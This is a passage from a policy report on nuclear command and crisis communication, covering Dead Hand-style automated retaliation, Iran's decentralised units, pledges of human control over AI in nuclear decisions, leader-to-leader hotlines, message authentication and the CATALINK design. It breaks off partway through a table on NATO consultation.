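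The prime minister also writes the letter without knowing how the war will begin, and may have written it four years earlier with a different enemy in mind. If the surviving authorities want peace, they have to reach the captain before he acts, because the letter's instructions cannot be negotiated.

### Semi-automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as "Dead Hand", to make sure it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, and Horowitz describe its main steps:

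1. Someone activated the system, which then monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it still had a link to the leadership.
3. If nobody answered, launch authority passed to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.
4. Rockets carrying radio transmitters could then broadcast the launch order to the surviving forces.

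Experts disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Some version may still be active. By most accounts it left the final decision to a person, so "semi-automatic" describes it better than "doomsday machine".

Perimeter would have frustrated an attacker who hoped to win by killing the Soviet leadership, but Moscow kept it secret during the Cold War, so it could not have discouraged American planners. In 2009, Soviet veterans gave the journalist Nicholas Thompson another reason for building it. A leader who trusted Perimeter to retaliate after his death had less need to launch at the first warning and could wait to see whether it was false. If the veterans were right, the system could have made the leadership less likely to launch by mistake.

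The system's safety depended on requiring two kinds of evidence, an explosion reading and a lost link to the leadership. Suppose that during a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false explosion reading and a 1 in 100 chance that the link fails for an innocent reason. If these are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000. Now suppose an enemy jams the link to gain an advantage in a conventional war. The link is then certain to fail, so the chance of a false trigger rises to 1 in 1,000. The enemy would have removed one of the two safeguards, perhaps without knowing that the system existed.

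Leaders who were still alive could presumably stop the process by answering. After the transmitter rockets flew, recalling the order would have required a working link to the forces that had just received it, but the order had gone through the emergency system because the normal links had failed. The officer in the bunker was the last person who could easily have refused. He would have been cut off from Moscow, with little to go on except the readings that had given him the authority to act.

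### Iran's isolated units in 2026

Iran has no nuclear weapons, but its 2026 war with the United States and Israel is a rare public case of a government that had prepared to lose many of its leaders and then did. The air campaign began on 28 February and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the head of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the elite branch of the armed forces. The IRGC had announced a "mosaic defence" in 2005 and later reorganised into 31 commands. Each has its own intelligence, weapons stocks and chain of command, according to The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026).

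Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera on 1 March that the country's military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and acting on general instructions given in advance (RFE/RL, *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*).

Iran continued to retaliate, firing large numbers of missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and diplomatic buildings, and at energy plants around the Persian Gulf. On 9 March The Soufan Center described the attacks as slower but still under way. Their persistence is good evidence that killing leaders does not quickly stop a force that has prepared for it, but weaker evidence that isolated units launched the attacks. Sascha Bruchmann, an analyst whom RFE/RL interviewed, took the barrages as a sign that the command system was still functioning.

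The clearest sign of lost control came from strikes in Oman, which Araghchi attributed to a mistake by autonomous units that the government could not reach directly. If he was right, these units kept fighting under their old instructions, and Tehran had no quick way to correct them. But he had a motive to blame isolated units, because that spared Iran from admitting to a deliberate attack on a neighbour. Neither account describes a specific order to stop that failed to arrive.

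Other claims about unauthorised strikes are speculation. Analysts suggested that loose control might help explain why missiles and drones hit hotels and shopping malls in the Gulf, but bad aim or deliberate targeting could explain the same damage. Turkey said it intercepted an Iranian missile on 4 March, and Azerbaijan accused Iran of a drone attack on an airport the next day. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both attacks. The denials could mean that Iran did not fire, that a unit fired without permission, or that the general was lying, and no public evidence shows which is true.

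Araghchi also wrote on 1 March that decentralisation "enables us to decide when—and how—war will end". It probably did make it harder for Iran's enemies to end the war by force. But a government whose units are isolated has less power to end a war by agreement, because it cannot promise that they will all stop fighting.

Iran had also announced its mosaic defence two decades before the attack, but this did not prevent it. The comparison is limited because nuclear retaliation would be far more frightening, but it is a reason not to assume that dispersed command will always deter. The consequences of a mistake differ even more. Iran could explain away a mistaken strike on Oman as the act of a unit it could not reach, but no government could expect its neighbour to accept that explanation for a nuclear explosion.

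### Proposals to let AI fill the gap

AI could help with lost contact by repairing communications or by acting without them. In a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Hruby treats more reliable communication and automated retaliation as separate uses with very different implications. Software that finds a working route for an order makes it less likely that anyone will have to act alone. Automated retaliation would take the decision away from both the leader and the local commander, because the software would launch if it found no route.

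A few people favour automated retaliation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own Dead Hand because hypersonic and stealthy missiles could destroy the command system before a president can respond. If an automated system made retaliation certain, an enemy would gain nothing from such an attack.

Horowitz names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as countries that might feel vulnerable enough to be tempted. He adds that autocrats who fear disobedience may like having fewer people between themselves and the weapons. Fast, AI-directed conventional warfare could increase the pressure, because leaders who fear losing before they have time to think may prefer to delegate or automate the decision beforehand.

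Governments have good reasons to resist giving machines more control over nuclear weapons. Horowitz points out that leaders usually want to keep control over escalation, and that militaries want systems that work and that they can test. Countries already plan for sudden conventional defeat, so a faster war need not change their nuclear plans. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who was responsible for America's nuclear bombers, rejected an uncrewed version of the new B-21, saying "I like the man in the loop". Russia has been more willing to experiment. Its Poseidon is a nuclear-armed underwater drone whose status is disputed. In theory, it could wait near an enemy coast for years with nobody aboard to question an order or notice a mistake.

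Automated launch could also support aggression. Perimeter was meant to respond to an attack on the Soviet Union, but *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) considers what would happen if Russia invaded a NATO member and set a computer to launch nuclear weapons if the alliance intervened. The threat may be easier to believe because fear of retaliation might stop a human leader from launching but would not stop a computer.

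The British surveys described earlier give some idea of the size of the effect. In the first, Schwartz and Horowitz told 800 members of the public either that Putin would decide whether to launch or that an AI system would launch by itself. Respondents told about the AI system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher. Of that group, 20% strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% of those told that Putin would decide.

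The results for 117 members of Parliament were weaker. In the 2025 version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz report that the politicians thought nuclear use about equally likely in both cases, at roughly 39%, but their support for defying the threat was about nine points lower when a machine would carry it out. The politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

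The surveys don't show that a real government could gain this advantage. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real rival would have to wonder whether the system existed and whether Putin had kept a way to switch it off, since any sensible leader would keep one. In the scenario, Russia's leaders were also alive and in contact with their forces, so the results provide evidence about blackmail but very little about retaliation after decapitation.

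One reason to keep humans in control is that warning systems can raise false alarms. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the computer was wrong and reported a malfunction. A machine designed to act on its own sensors would have treated the warning as real.

Machine learning systems learn from examples, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that there are no data from nuclear wars. Engineers would have to train the systems on simulations, which reflect what their designers expect a war to look like. The Soviet Union had a similar problem with VRYAN, a computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Officials gave it selective evidence of American aggression, and its output contributed to the war scare of 1983. A system that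 treats lost contact as evidence of attack would also give anyone with a jammer some influence over the launch decision.

Automated launch offers little that a few well-protected human commanders could not provide, since either would show an attacker that killing the leadership will not prevent retaliation. Defenders of automation fairly point out that people make mistakes too, and that a tired officer in a bunker might do worse than good software. But a machine would also carry out threats that a person would refuse to carry out at the last moment, and those are the threats a government is most likely to regret having made. The case for human control is strong for a country whose weapons can survive an attack. A country with a small and vulnerable arsenal has more reason to be tempted by automation, but better communications links and harder-to-find weapons would meet the need with less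 danger.

### What governments have promised

Several governments have publicly supported human control of nuclear use. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), by Daryl Kimball, gathers most of the statements. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. The newest statement comes from the meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

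| Date | Who | Promise | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Joint working paper |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Statements after a meeting |
| 2024 | US Congress | AI should not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Policy written into law |
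| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep AI in NC3 under human control | Non-binding resolution |
| May 2026 | Russia | Human judgement plays a decisive role, under the highest military and political leaders | Report to a treaty conference |
| 2026 | United States | A human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing decisions to start or end nuclear use | Report to the same conference |
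| November 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | No major military operation without human involvement | Bessent's account |

The Russian statement makes a pledge that, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, Moscow had still not made in January 2026. Kimball gives no examples from India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan.

None of this amounts to a treaty. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow machines that decide to launch, but have not formally committed to renouncing them. The first draft of a 2023 American-led declaration on military AI included human control of nuclear decisions, but the published version left it out.

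The Shenzhen understanding is especially vague. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks AsiaOne carried, and neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi also met Putin in Shenzhen, and that the three promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but reached no new arms-control agreement.

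A treaty would be difficult to verify because how much a computer decides, unlike the number of missiles, is something inspectors cannot see from outside. Horowitz also expects that the countries most tempted to automate would be the least willing to sign.

Kimball also argues that a human "in the loop" is not enough, because a president with minutes to decide may just pick from a list of targets drawn up by software. The concern is practical, since the head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission of analysing data. Kimball wants governments to keep warning software physically separate from launch authority, bar AI from choosing nuclear targets, and report regularly to an international group of experts. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the broad principle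 into operational safeguards.

Most of these promises concern whether a person or a machine decides, but don't specify which person. A submarine captain with sealed orders is a human in control, and so was the officer in Perimeter's bunker. The American law is more specific, referring to the president's decisions, and the Russian statement mentions the highest leadership, but neither covers what happens when nobody can reach those leaders.

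Governments could close part of that gap by declaring that lost contact alone will never authorise a launch. The declaration would reveal no codes or locations and would reassure a rival that a failed satellite could not start a nuclear war. But a rival might also read it as permission to cut the links, so a government would need to add that its forces could still retaliate after a confirmed nuclear attack, even if its leaders were killed.

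## Keeping a line open between adversaries

A government can announce in peacetime that it will never launch nuclear weapons in response to a satellite failure. In a crisis, it may have only minutes to persuade a frightened rival that a particular outage or alert is harmless. Governments keep hotlines for this purpose.

A hotline works only if it connects, the recipient can tell who sent the message and understands it as the sender meant it, and someone with authority replies. Jamming and intrusion threaten the connection, forgery casts doubt on the sender's identity, and machine translation can change the meaning. AI has little effect on whether anyone chooses to reply.

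### Slow letters in 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had no direct line. On 26 October 1962 Khrushchev sent a long letter suggesting a settlement. The American embassy in Moscow had to translate it, encode it and cable it home in pieces, and nearly twelve hours passed before Washington had the whole text. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled that a Western Union messenger came by bicycle to collect his coded telegrams.

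The next day Radio Moscow broadcast a second, harsher letter, which demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Some of Kennedy's advisers wondered whether Khrushchev was still in charge. Both letters were genuine, but the advisers did not know which one represented Soviet policy.

When Khrushchev decided on 28 October to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, he had his reply read out on the radio because that was quicker than a diplomatic cable. But radio is a poor substitute for a hotline because everyone can hear it. Kennedy wanted his promise to remove American missiles from Turkey to stay secret, so his brother Robert delivered it in person to Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador.

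Murphy argues that the lack of a reliable direct line brought the world closer to nuclear catastrophe. Delays in communication left each side acting on old information, but also gave both leaders time to calm down.

### From teleprinters to risk reduction centres

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. It used teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. The designers chose text because people mishear speech and tend to answer it before thinking. Each side writes in its own language and the other side translates. Text also rules out impersonation by voice cloning, which was not a concern in 1963.

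On the hotline between Washington and Moscow, each government made its own tapes of random characters to encrypt messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other's capital, so neither had to reveal its better ciphers. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. A Danish bulldozer driver and a Finnish farmer each cut the cable by accident. The governments added satellite links in 1978 and fax machines in 1986, and moved to computers in 2008.

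The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, and American carriers launched aircraft to help it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were in the air. On 11 September 2001, Putin wanted a similar explanation but could not get one.

Notices about missile tests and exercises are too routine for a leaders' hotline. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, where staff exchange these notices day and night. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gives the other at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile launch. Exchanging messages every day also keeps the equipment tested and the staff in practice.

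Much of that traffic used to concern New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia stopped sending those notices in 2023, and Perry World House notes that the treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, so the centres now have fewer messages to exchange.

None of these upgrades solved a problem that Ashton Carter raised in 1987, as quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020). The hotline ends in the two capitals, so it could help stop a nuclear war only if each side spared the other's capital.

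### Which lines work in late 2026

Most of the recent evidence about Russian lines comes from Russian officials. Life.ru's *Горячие линии работают* (2026) reports that Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said in June 2026 that the hotlines with Washington were functional and that Moscow would keep its agreements on missile launches and large exercises. A month earlier, he had said the two governments were holding no talks on strategic stability. RT's *Грушко подтвердил наличие канала экстренной связи России и НАТО* (2026) reports that his colleague Alexander Grushko said Russia uses its emergency channel with NATO when it needs to.

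Both outlets receive Russian state money, and Moscow has an interest in looking responsible. But the claims are easy to believe, because Washington and NATO could quickly contradict them and other contacts are active. РИА Новости's *Путин и Трамп договорились продолжить личные контакты* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Putin spoke by telephone on 9 October and agreed to stay in personal contact. RuNews24.ru's *От первого звонка до очного визита* (2026) describes a regular channel between Russian foreign intelligence and the CIA, whose director visited Moscow in August.

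| Line | Equipment | Willingness to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow | Working, by Russian accounts | Good at present, since the presidents are talking |
| NATO–Moscow | Working, by Russian accounts | Russia says it uses the line when necessary |
| Washington–Beijing: leaders' line agreed in 1998, defence line in 2008 | No publicly known fault | Doubtful in a confrontation, despite the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 |
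| India–Pakistan: line between the heads of military operations, set up in 1971 | Worked in May 2025 after initial trouble | Pakistan rebuffed a message on 7 May 2025 and asked for a call three days later |
| India–China: lines between border commanders | A new one opened in 2021 | Little public evidence |

Efforts to extend launch notices to more countries have gone badly. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other states proposed that countries give a day's notice of long-range missile and space launches. Lenta.ru's *Стала известна реакция России на предложение США сообщать о запусках ракет* (2026) reported that Russia's foreign ministry called the idea unrealistic and muddled. Russia must already give the United States a day's notice of missile launches, so it presumably objected to including space launches or to informing so many governments.

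### Broken lines and unanswered calls

*To the Point of Failure* (Walker and Wehsener, 2022) distinguishes equipment that breaks from equipment that works but goes unused. Engineers can repair a broken line, but whether a government answers is outside their control.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed the United States. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing declined. Its defence ministry later said the shooting had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. The line was working, but China protested by refusing the call when the two militaries had most to explain to each other.

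In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, American diplomats also spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to answer the telephone. Walker and Wehsener cite Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, who says Beijing fears that rivals will use crisis lines to spread disinformation. Chinese officials have also told their American counterparts that hotlines are like seat belts that encourage a reckless driver to speed. Beijing has a bargaining motive as well. *Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025) cites a Chinese working paper that supports better crisis communication, but only after broader security conditions improve, when governments would have less need of a hotline.

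A refusal does less damage than an unexplained silence because the caller at least knows that the message arrived. Austin could tell that Beijing was angry, and he did not have to wonder whether someone had cut the line.

The American and Russian militaries had the opposite problem in Syria, where officers on both sides answered the line but did not trust what they heard. They had set up this "deconfliction line" to keep their forces out of each other's way. According to Steins, it worked at first, but Russian officers began to use it for vague threats. Eventually they warned American troops to leave a position before an attack. The Americans replied that they were staying, but the Russians misread this and attacked, and dozens of Russians were killed or wounded.

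This account seems to describe the battle near Khasham in February 2018, but American officials gave a different one at the time. They said they had used the line to warn Russian officers about an advancing force, and the officers had denied it was theirs. Many of the dead turned out to be Russian mercenaries. In both versions, the line connected and people replied. Communication failed because one side threatened or misled the other, so stronger radios would not have prevented the deaths.

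In May 2025, India and Pakistan had an unreliable military hotline and, by India's account, a refusal to talk. Walker and Wehsener quote a description of the hotline as having been "noisy and unreliable with frequent breakdowns" for decades. On 7 May, India attacked sites in Pakistan that it said belonged to terrorists. India's head of military operations, Rajiv Ghai, said afterwards that he had tried to explain the strikes to his counterpart and had been "brusquely turned down". For the next three days, the two countries exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire.

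On 10 May Pakistan asked to talk. According to India's foreign ministry, Pakistani officers had technical trouble connecting to the hotline, so their embassy in Delhi passed on the request at 12:37. An Indian and a Pakistani officer spoke at 15:35 and agreed that both sides would stop firing at 17:00. Within hours each side accused the other of violations, but the ceasefire held, and the two officers spoke again two days later.

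Three hours is a long time to arrange a telephone call between two nuclear powers that are attacking each other's air bases. The fault explains only part of the delay, since the foreign ministry said the timing also depended on when Ghai was free. The embassy mattered because it gave Pakistan another way to request the call. It is harder to say how much the hotline contributed to the ceasefire, because American officials were telephoning both governments that day, and the American and Indian governments still disagree about whose calls brought it about.

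### Proving who sent a message

The 2025 impersonation of Marco Rubio showed that a familiar voice is no longer good evidence of who is calling. Governments have four main ways to authenticate a message, and each has a weakness.

A cryptographic signature is a string of characters that the sender's device calculates from the message and a secret key. The recipient checks it with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered even one word. A forger who can clone the sender's voice still can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. Including the time and a serial number in the signed message prevents anyone from passing off an old message as new.

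A valid digital signature proves only that someone used the right key. It cannot show whether the president was at the keyboard, an aide had stolen the device, or a mutineer was giving orders. The two governments also have to exchange keys before the crisis, in a way that both trust.

Pre-agreed codes assign a meaning to a short phrase or number. Steins gives the example of a code for "No launch detected". Codes are quick, need no translation during the crisis, and work over a link that carries only a few characters a second. A separate distress code can warn that an intruder has got into the system or that the sender is acting under threat. But codes cover only the situations planners thought of. Few people in 2001 would have written a code for "our alert is a response to hijacked airliners". Someone can also steal a codebook, and staff who never practise with one will misuse it.

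Biometrics identify a person by his body. Steins rates four kinds:

| Method | Security | Ease of use between states | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voiceprint | Medium | High | High |
| Face recognition | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Fingerprint | Medium to high | High | Medium to low |
| Iris or retina scan | High | Medium | Low |

Voiceprints are the most vulnerable to misuse, and AI has been getting better at copying voices and faces. Fingerprints and irises are safer, but a leader cannot change their fingerprints if the data leaks. Governments may also refuse to share such data with an enemy. They would not have to share it if the scan only unlocked the sender's own device, but the recipient would then have to trust that the device had actually checked the sender's identity. A president may also die in the crisis, so the system must be able to recognise a successor.

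The recipient of a message can ask over a second channel whether it is real. A foreign minister might call back on a number he already has, or send his ambassador to ask in person. A forger then has to control both channels. Checking takes time, which was also the problem with intermediaries in the Geneva exercise of February 2026. The two channels may also share a cable or a compromised ministry network. If no reply comes over the second channel, the recipient is hardly better off than before.

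These methods work best together. An iris scan could unlock the device and a key could authenticate the text, with a distress code in case someone is forcing the sender to write. It would be worth waiting for an ambassador, if there is time, when a message could lead to war. No combination of methods can prove that the sender is telling the truth, even when the message is genuine, as the Americans in Syria discovered.

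### What a spare line adds

Hotline designers usually guard against failure by adding links. If two links each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail at once 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

If there is also a 5% chance that a single cause, such as a flaw in shared software, disables every link at once, the chance of losing contact becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. A third link lowers it only to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%.

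| Number of links | No shared cause | 1% chance of a shared cause | 5% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |

If a government has two links and a 5% risk of a shared failure that disables every link, it gains much more by reducing that risk to 1% than by buying a third link. The government might do this by running the links over different routes, with separate power and software from different suppliers.

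These numbers are invented, but a real example of the mistake occurred in November 1961. The headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, suddenly lost contact with the air defence command and three missile-warning systems. Walker and Wehsener note that officers there wondered whether an attack had begun. The lines were supposed to be independent, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

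AI-assisted intrusion makes shared software the most worrying common cause of failure. An intruder who exploits software used on several routes could disable them all at a chosen time, whereas a storm or a bulldozer usually cuts one route at a random time.

### CATALINK, part by part

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, promotes a backup hotline called CATALINK, a name formed from "cataclysm" and "link". It would connect the leaders of all nine nuclear-armed states and supplement existing lines. The idea came out of workshops in 2019, and the Nautilus Institute published the first detailed design in 2020. CATALINK now has three parts.

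The Puck is a small messaging device for a national leader, similar to a 1990s pager, that would send short texts and perhaps images. Its design uses as few components as possible because each one could hide a flaw. The hardware and software designs are public, and a government that distrusts foreign chips could have its own factory make them. Mathematicians have proved that the code at the core of the operating system does what its specification requires.

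Pairs of governments would exchange secret keys in person before any crisis, much as Washington and Moscow did with their tapes in 1963. Both ends would hold the same key, so the system would not rely on public-key methods, which future quantum computers might break. But a recipient could not use the key to prove to an ally who wrote a message, since he could have written it himself with the same key. Users would need a password and a physical security key to log in.

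The Broker connects the Puck to the network. Keeping this job out of the Puck should leave the Puck with less software for an intruder to attack.

The Resilient Omnifrequency Crisis Communications System (ROCCS) is a mesh network, in which every node can pass a message to several neighbours, so the message can take another route if some nodes are lost. The 2020 design favours nodes on ships, which raise fewer regulatory problems than aircraft and would be harder to destroy than stations on land. Messages could also travel by satellite, fibre-optic cable or radio. The network would stay on and carry constant encrypted traffic, so an eavesdropper could not tell when leaders had started to talk.

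The design's main weakness is speed. Starting the Puck, typing a message, sending it, and decrypting and reading it at the other end would take about ten minutes if the recipient were ready. A question and its answer would take at least twenty, which is longer than a president might have to decide after a missile warning. Leaders could save time by storing messages that both sides had translated and agreed on beforehand. Even so, CATALINK looks more useful for slowing a crisis that unfolds over days, or for ending a war, than for checking a warning while missiles may be in the air.

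It could let a third government send the same text to both rivals at once, which a two-country hotline cannot do. The mediator does the same in the version of the email game in which the players escape deadlock.

The designers hoped to build a prototype of the Puck in a year for $10 million to $12 million, and the network in two years for roughly $20 million. Yet in March 2026, almost six years later, the Institute for Security and Technology still described CATALINK as a blueprint. Switzerland and Germany pay for the work, and no nuclear-armed state has publicly adopted the system. Money is probably not the main obstacle, since the system would cost about as much as a few missiles.

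### When political will is missing

At the institute's workshop in February 2026, former Pentagon official David Helvey argued that better equipment would not be enough, because even the most resilient military line will fail if one side hesitates to respond. People on both sides need to know each other beforehand, and someone on each side needs permission to speak.

Reducing refusals can improve the chance of getting an answer more than adding another link. Suppose, in the redundancy calculation, that the rival refuses to answer 30% of the calls that reach it. With two links and a 5% shared risk of failure, a caller gets an answer about 65.8% of the time. Adding a third link raises this to 66.4%, while keeping two links and halving the refusals raises it to 79.9%.

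Better equipment can overcome some of officials' reluctance to use a hotline. Walker and Wehsener list fear of impersonation and fear of foreign hardware among the reasons officials avoid one, and a device with strong authentication and a public design addresses both. They also observe that many governments would rather have a sensitive message fail than be intercepted, which is a good argument for encryption. Better equipment would not have changed China's decision in 2023, because Beijing did not doubt that the caller was Austin.

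The institute's publications therefore combine technical and political measures. In May 2025 Steins recommended biometric checks and a mesh network hardened against electromagnetic pulse. He also wanted governments to agree on voluntary rules under which they would staff hotlines at all hours, make no threats over them, and settle in advance how to authenticate messages. Participants in the 2026 workshop called for cryptographic proof of identity at every stage. Murphy's paper of November 2026 also makes both kinds of recommendation.

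The rules would be slow to negotiate, and Steins concedes that a rival could stall or manipulate the talks. Hardened networks also carry a political risk, since an opponent may see them as preparation for fighting a nuclear war. Regular practice is easier to arrange. Walker and Wehsener recommend frequent rehearsals with the other side, more trained operators, and clear procedures for who decides to call, who writes the message and who sends it. *From Stockholm to Islamabad*, published by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, similarly argues for "institutionalized habits of dialogue" alongside hotlines and formal agreements.

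Governments could also confirm receipt of a message separately from replying to it. The Puck would send a receipt automatically once the recipient's device had decrypted the message. On older lines, a duty officer could have standing permission to confirm within minutes that a message had arrived and to say when to expect an answer. This would concede nothing, and his government could still refuse to talk. In 2001, American diplomats would have learned from such a confirmation that their calls had reached the right people, though not what Beijing meant to do.

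## Keeping allies informed

A hotline connects two rivals, but a government that has promised to defend an ally also has to reach that ally, usually in the same few hours. An ally that stops believing the promise may decide to provide for its own defense, and an opponent that doubts the allies agree may try to split them. The protector also needs to know what the ally is about to do, because an ally's conventional attack could start a nuclear war that the protector never chose.

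Allies fear both abandonment, in which their protector stays out of their war, and entrapment, in which it drags them into one. *A Nuclear Veto?* (Majnemer, 2025) cites research by Lauren Sukin in South Korea, which found that greater faith in the American promise to defend the country can increase public support for a South Korean bomb. Sukin's explanation is that people who believe the United States would use nuclear weapons for them also worry that it might do so against their wishes. Allies therefore want advance notice of any nuclear action as well as a promise that the United States will fight for them.

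### The alert of October 1973

In June 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to consult each other urgently if nuclear war threatened. Washington had discussed the text with Britain but not with all its NATO allies. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation* (Michaels, 2022), some allies concluded that Washington now ranked talks with Moscow above talks with them.

Four months later, Israel was fighting Egypt and Syria, and American officials feared that Soviet troops would intervene. Early on 25 October, Henry Kissinger and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ordered American forces to DEFCON 3 to deter Soviet intervention, according to the National Security Archive. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, in an article that Bunk republished, calls this "probably the most dangerous moment" of the later Cold War.

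The alert extended to American bases in allied countries. Kissinger told the British ambassador during the night, but most allied governments heard only after the order had gone out, and the news soon reached the press. If Moscow had asked, a West German minister could not have explained why American forces in his country were preparing for war.

The Soviet Union did not respond with a nuclear alert, and the crisis eased within days. The episode is good evidence that surprise damages trust between allies, but weak evidence that it leads to nuclear war. The communication lines were also working, and Washington chose to act before consulting its allies. If the lines had been jammed, allies could not have known whether Washington had chosen not to consult them or had been unable to reach them.

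### An ally that hears nothing

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it has many conventional missiles and a plan, known as Kill Chain, to destroy North Korean launchers if an attack looks imminent. Lost contact could turn that plan into a nuclear war as follows:

1. During a clash at sea, jamming and a network intrusion cut the lines between Seoul and Washington. South Korean leaders see North Korean launchers leaving their bases and cannot find out what the United States intends to do.
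2. They decide that they may have to fight alone, and that their missiles will achieve most before the North fires.
3. They attack the launchers and some command bunkers.
4. North Korea's leaders see a threat to their command system, for which their 2022 law prescribes an immediate nuclear strike.

The United States would then be in a nuclear war without having known about the attack that set it off.

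The second step is the least likely. American and South Korean officers share a headquarters, and tens of thousands of American troops are stationed in South Korea, so Seoul would seldom be without any information. An ally that hosts no American troops would have less information.

### Two accounts of one missile

On 15 November 2022 a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near Ukraine. President Zelensky called it a Russian attack. By the next day Poland, the United States and NATO thought it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile, but Zelensky still disagreed. Ukraine is not a NATO member, but the case shows that friendly governments can interpret the same explosion differently. NATO's larger members had an unusual advantage that day because many of their leaders were at a summit in Bali and could meet in person.

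Suppose instead that five frontline allies have lost contact, and that each has an independent 10% chance of mistaking such an accident for an attack. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If only one does, its government might disperse its aircraft and demand retaliation while the other four appeal for calm.

An opponent could misread this as a sign that the alliance was divided and push on, crossing a line that all five would in fact defend. Or it might take the most alarmed government as a guide to the real plan, dismiss the calm statements as cover, and conclude that an attack was more likely.

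NATO considers it a strength that Washington, London and Paris make separate decisions about their nuclear weapons, because an adversary has to account for all three. That seems right as long as the three can coordinate. If they can't, a Russian leader who receives a reassuring message from one capital cannot know whether it applies to the other two.

### Hoax calls

On the night of the Przewodów explosion, while President Andrzej Duda of Poland was speaking with a series of allied leaders, his staff put through a Russian prankster posing as Emmanuel Macron. In a recording of more than seven minutes, Duda described his talks with President Biden and NATO's secretary general and said he did not want a war with Russia. His office later confirmed the call and said he had become suspicious and ended it. In March of that year, an impostor posing as Ukraine's prime minister had reached the British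 defence secretary, Ben Wallace, by video call, which Britain blamed on the Russian state.

Neither call did any obvious military harm. If Russian officials listened to Duda, they may even have found him reassuring. But the pranksters got through to a president on one of the tensest nights of the war, apparently without a cloned voice.

A hostile caller could use the same opening to divide allies. Someone posing as Macron could tell Duda's successor that France is privately offering Russia a deal. If he believes it, he may stop sharing his plans with Paris. Even if he doesn't, his staff will have to check the claim, and they will be suspicious of the real Macron's next call. French officials will notice only that the Poles are telling them less. Poland may then move its forces without telling France, which leaves France unable to explain the movement to Moscow. A single phone call could start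 this route to nuclear use, but it is less likely to be completed than the Korean one because it has more steps.

### How NATO consults, and how long it might take

The United States keeps about 100 nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. NATO says a nuclear mission needs explicit approval from its Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. The group's 31 members, every ally except France, decide by consensus. But only the United States can release its bombs. Majnemer finds that allies without bombs on their soil have few practical means of stopping it from acting alone. A host country has more, since it can ground its own pilots or close its airspace.

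NATO's Athens Guidelines of 1962 made the promise of consultation depend on the kind of Soviet attack. The times in the last column are rough estimates.

| Soviet action | Consultation before NATO used nuclear weapons | Time available |
|---|---|---|
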